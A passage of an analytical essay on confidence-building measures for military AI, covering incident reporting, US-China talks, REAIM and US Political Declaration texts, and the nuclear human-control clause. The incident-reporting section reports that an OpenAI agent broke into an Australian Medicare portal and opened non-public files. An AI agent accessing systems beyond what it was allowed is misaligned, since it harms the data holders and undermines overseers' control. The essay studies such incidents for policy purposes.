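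The participants could not settle what should count as an incident. A model found to be capable of designing a biochemical agent is dangerous before anyone uses it, while a disinformation campaign may use an ordinary model on a huge scale. A reporting form designed for one of these cases would work badly for the other, and if every odd output qualified, the important reports would be hard to find.

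They also left open who should collect the reports and why anyone would report honestly. A company would worry about its trade secrets and its users' privacy. Other industries handle these concerns with anonymous data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. The system could be as simple as an informal meeting between companies or as ambitious as an international body modelled on the computer emergency response teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks.

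### Three obstacles

The conclusion of the proceedings lists three obstacles to the whole programme. One is that technologists know far more than policymakers about what models can do. Diplomats can't offer a rival much reassurance about abilities they don't know their own country's models have. Participants wanted more frank conversations between the two groups, but such meetings had depended on volunteers with time to organise them.

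There was also no obvious coordinator for an incident database, which would need money, staff and an owner whom all sides trust. Participants considered new offices inside existing agencies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as well as new international institutions. Two groups independently suggested an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. The workshop proceedings call this analogy potentially problematic.

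Weak incentives for states are probably the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome. The workshop suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring, first with access to testing facilities and later with data and subsidies. The proceedings acknowledge that this may not be enough for the United States and China, which already have plenty of data. The offer would therefore appeal least to the two countries whose cooperation matters most. Weaker states may also object if they suspect that openness will expose them more than it exposes stronger ones.

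### Incident reporting since 2023

Governments have since begun to require incident reports, though so far mainly to domestic authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws specify who receives the reports and when they are due, which the workshop did not, but a foreign government will see a report only if someone passes it on.

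A civilian case from Australia shows how slowly that can happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The government heard of it only in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

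- **18 June:** the agent gains access.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity after a separate incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
- **11 September:** staff read the email.
- **15 September:** the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority.
- **22 September:** the agency first contacts OpenAI for details.

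OpenAI noticed nothing for more than half of the 84 days before the email. A hotline would not have shortened that period, because nobody yet had news to pass on. A named contact and a deadline could have saved most of the next four weeks, while OpenAI was waiting to finish its investigation. The company has said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better arrangements on the receiving side would also have helped. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

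This happened between an American company and a friendly government, over a health agency's statistics. A company that found its agent inside a Chinese ministry's network would face a much harder decision, and Beijing might well take the intrusion for espionage. The workshop did little to prepare for such a case. The proceedings left out cyber risks on the grounds that lawyers and diplomats had already done much work on the subject and it deserved its own forum.

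The United States and China have since agreed to create a state-to-state channel for AI-related incidents. They announced it after a summit in Washington in September 2026, along with a dialogue on AI to meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

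On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both ideas closely resemble measures in the proceedings, although that doesn't show that the negotiators took them from there. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

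A week after Bessent's remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent emphasised their agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence, he described it as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention whether the incident channel had begun operating.

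If it does, its users will have a different task from Austin's in 2023, when he called about something China had done. A call about a model from the caller's own country may be easier to answer than Austin's, but it will be harder to make because the calling government has to admit a fault to its main rival, possibly before it understands what went wrong.

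## How far did REAIM and the US Political Declaration adopt these measures?

The REAIM documents and the Political Declaration endorse the mildest of the proposals, which are principles, talks, better testing and exchanges of good practice. These texts had to be acceptable to dozens of governments, whereas an incident channel required agreement only between Washington and Beijing. None of the texts requires notice of a deployment, sets rules for encounters between autonomous systems or lets one state check another. The 2026 REAIM document comes closest to what the scholars proposed, but neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

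### What the texts ask for

| Text | Dialogue | Shared practice | Notification | Incident rules | Verification | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Planned, among endorsers | A common list | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes, among endorsers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
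| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No, but suggests crisis communication | No, but suggests visits | No |

The 2023 REAIM Call to Action mentions the risk of unintended escalation, but its remedies are general. It calls on governments to write national strategies, exchange lessons on reducing risk and continue their discussions. It also calls on companies to share good practice where security and trade secrets allow.

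The US State Department launched the Political Declaration at the same summit, and it was more concrete about how a state should run its own forces. The February version listed twelve practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The November revision, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten. They include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training against automation bias, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures and to continue discussions with one another.

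Confidence-building measures first appear by name in the Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024). Paragraph 11 encourages "trust and confidence building measures" but gives no examples, so a government could claim to have followed it by doing almost anything. Paragraph 23 of the Pathways to Action, which REAIM produced in A Coruña, is more helpful. It suggests that states:

- share information on their policies, their oversight arrangements and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessment;
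- hold joint seminars, workshops and table-top exercises;
- explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence;
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

All four resemble earlier proposals. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested sharing procedures while withholding technical methods, and the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop had proposed both exercises and hotlines. The Pathways also recommend a responsible official in each relevant department, directories of contacts and incident reporting within each country. Without a directory, reports may go to a general address, as when OpenAI reported its agent's intrusion in Australia to a public inbox.

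The wording makes it easy for governments to do nothing. The measures are voluntary, visits and exchanges of information must be consistent with national security, and states need only consider acting on crisis communication. There is no deadline, and nobody collects the information. The Blueprint notes that AI could help to verify compliance with arms control agreements. But where it and the Pathways call for verification of military AI itself, they mean an owner checking that its own system works as specified, with no role for a rival.

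### The nuclear clause

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration asked states to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reported. The November revision dropped this clause, the Blueprint restored it almost unchanged in 2024, and the Pathways omit it again.

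The revised text gives no reason for the deletion. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through the revised version paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the deletion, although Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the Declaration. One possible reason, though this is only a guess, is that governments opposed to nuclear weapons disliked a sentence that treats their use as a sovereign decision. The clause returned in the Blueprint with a reference to "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which would answer that objection.

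On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only one of these nuclear statements that the United States made jointly with a rival. It is also narrower than the Blueprint's wording because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision. The difference would have mattered in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a state could replace Petrov with software as long as a leader still gave the order to launch, whereas the Blueprint's wording would also require a person to remain in control at his post.

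In 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of the Biden–Xi affirmation in resolution 80/23, along with a French and British pledge that uses the broader formula. Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore institute RSIS. RSIS explains both this vote and the gap in the Pathways by saying that nuclear powers don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States had accepted the broader clause in the Blueprint a year earlier. Governments may be willing to describe their own policy but not to let the General Assembly make it a standard for judging them.

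As Bessent described it, the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without "a human being involved". That may be a weaker requirement than human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

### Is the Political Declaration itself a confidence-building measure?

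In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz lists the US Political Declaration among existing confidence-building measures (CBMs) and credits it with starting to create shared norms of responsible behaviour. He counts dialogue and norm-building as CBMs, so the Declaration clearly qualifies under his definition.

The Declaration matches Desjardins's four kinds of measure less closely. Its promises to publish information and hold discussions belong to the first kind, information-sharing and communication, but each government decides what information is "appropriate", and the discussions are among endorsers. It does not provide for inspections or observers. Paragraph F requires that a system's data and design be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence staff, and Steene and Jenks stress that it gives outsiders no such access. The Declaration also has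 no rules of the road, such as what distance a captain should keep from a foreign autonomous ship, what signals to use or whom to call. The nuclear clause, which has since been removed, came closest to the fourth kind, limits on operations.

The Declaration could still make crises less likely, because better testing should reduce accidents whether or not rivals believe what the text says. Horowitz and Scharre had also wanted to promote better testing. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "only a first step", and its endorsers can add measures later.

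The main objection is that statements by one country, or by a group of friendly ones, don't reassure the rivals whose fears matter. A Chinese commander who sees an American drone stray off course has no particular reason to be reassured by a promise the United States and its partners made to one another to test their drones. China did not endorse the Declaration, and in October 2023 it put forward its own Global AI Initiative, which Lawfare describes as an alternative response. Unilateral rules can still help if a rival can see them being followed, which was Shugart's argument for applying the existing encounter rules to uncrewed systems. But most of the Declaration concerns training, design and paperwork inside defence ministries, which a rival can't observe. The Declaration is best understood as a weak CBM among its endorsers and little more than a public statement to everyone else.

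In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called the Declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. This is a fair criticism of the Declaration as arms control, because it prohibits no weapon, but it matters less for a CBM, which can be useful without prohibiting anything.

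Horowitz isn't a disinterested judge, because he headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2023 and so worked for one of the departments that produced the Declaration. Kahn was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, when the first version appeared, and she welcomed it as a potential building block, according to The Broodle's *should algorithms control nuclear weapons launch codes*. These facts don't show that either scholar shaped the text. Steene and Jenks credit officials and officers in the State and Defense departments, together with allies and partners, and identify only Steene by name. They trace one paragraph, the commitment to reduce unintended bias, to the "equitable" principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

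### Who endorsed what

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 57 (February 2023) | Yes | Yes | No, not invited |
| Political Declaration | 32 (1 November 2023), 60 (spring 2026) | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action | 61 (September 2024) | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | 35 (5 February 2026), 40 (26 February 2026) | No | No | No |

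Published counts of endorsers differ, mainly because some authors round them and governments can join late. For the Call to Action, RSIS gives more than 50 states, while Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* gives about sixty. The society's note gives the exact figure, 57, and adds that Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the Call. The Declaration had no announced endorsers when that note appeared at the end of October 2023, and two days later Vice President Harris announced 32. For the Blueprint, johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* gives 61 and says 30 more countries, including China, sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse it.

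The two counts of states endorsing the Pathways, 35 and 40, probably differ because some states joined in the three weeks after the summit. Horowitz and Kahn were writing about a week after it ended, and RSIS published its count on 26 February. By either count, fewer than half of the 85 states that attended endorsed the Pathways.

The major powers' support fell as the texts became more specific about CBMs. China accepted only the Call to Action, which doesn't mention them. The United States accepted both the Call to Action and the Blueprint, which mentions CBMs without giving examples. Neither country accepted the Pathways. The demands of paragraph 23 probably don't explain this, since a government could endorse it and do very little.

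Broader politics seem a better explanation. Delegates in A Coruña said that tensions between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn agree, and add that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS also points to momentum lost because the summit was held later than planned, having been scheduled for the second half of 2025. It rejects the theory that a rival UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions.

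Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a shift in American policy from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist approach under Trump. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so the paper is not independent of him, but the American refusal to endorse the Pathways fits its description. In a statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China says that it favours prudence and multilateralism in military AI and that it will advance "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into the armed forces.

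### Where the talks stand

The Political Declaration still has its endorsers, but work under it appears to have slowed. Steene and Jenks expected the endorsing states to meet regularly from early 2024 to exchange good practice and lessons. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were writing of capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. REAIM's future is unclear. The A Coruña summit ended without naming a next host, and the Pathways left out a permanent dialogue mechanism that REAIM's Global Commission, an expert body, had recommended in 2025.

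One of the United Nations' two sets of talks covers military AI in general. It follows from General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and 2025, and led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation spoke there. In the resulting brief, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026), she argues that no state can manage the risks alone because they may arise from interactions among different countries' systems and doctrines. This is also a good argument for including rivals, though informal exchanges are not binding.

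The older talks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal with autonomous weapons. A review conference in November 2026 adopted a final declaration but left the next negotiating mandate unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Governments remain divided between binding rules and a less formal process. The talks require consensus, so wide support isn't enough. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states have backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

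The United States and China have moved further with each other than either has in these larger forums, but they describe their new talks differently. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless if both sides know they mean the same technology, but a working incident channel will need more exact definitions than either phrase provides.

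Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they disagreed about global rules. A bilateral arrangement on incidents is therefore more likely to come next than American support for a new REAIM text. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

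### Turning general wording into working measures

UNIDIR's 2024 approach is one of three proposals that would give the general commitments more substance. Many states would develop the measures together, which fits China's preference for multilateral over bilateral arrangements and gives a say to countries that will buy military AI from others. This is likely to be slower than a bilateral approach. Two navies can agree on a signalling rule between themselves and try it out, while a large group that has to agree on every word may produce another document like the Blueprint.

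Romansky's 2025 paper draws lessons from the European Union. The EU has long experience of getting governments with different laws and interests to agree on common terms and procedures, and the lack of agreed definitions was one obstacle to CBMs in cyberspace. Common forms for reporting on legal reviews or risk assessments would make the information exchange in paragraph 23 more useful, because readers could compare countries' answers. The EU is a weaker model for reassuring an adversary, because most of its members are military allies and its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

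Miotto would adapt the Vienna Document, under which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) share military information. Of the three proposals, this one builds on the most detailed existing system. Each year the states exchange data on their forces and major weapons. They announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 or more troops or 250 or more battle tanks, and invite observers if it involves 13,000 or more troops. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year. A state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which the other state must provide within 48 hours.

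Much of this could carry over to AI. States might report every year on the kinds of autonomous system they field and how they test them, give notice before exercising large numbers of them, and answer questions about strange behaviour within two days. It would be harder to decide what should trigger a notice. Inspectors can count tanks, but counting would not reveal a software update that lets a thousand existing drones choose their own routes. A threshold based on the number of uncrewed vehicles in an exercise would be easier to check, although it would not cover AI used inside a headquarters.

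In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's 48-hour procedure to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border. Russia did not explain them, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure at least put Russia's silence on record, which is of some use to third countries deciding whom to believe. A European regime also would not cover the rivalry that most concerns Horowitz and Shugart, because China is not a member of the OSCE.
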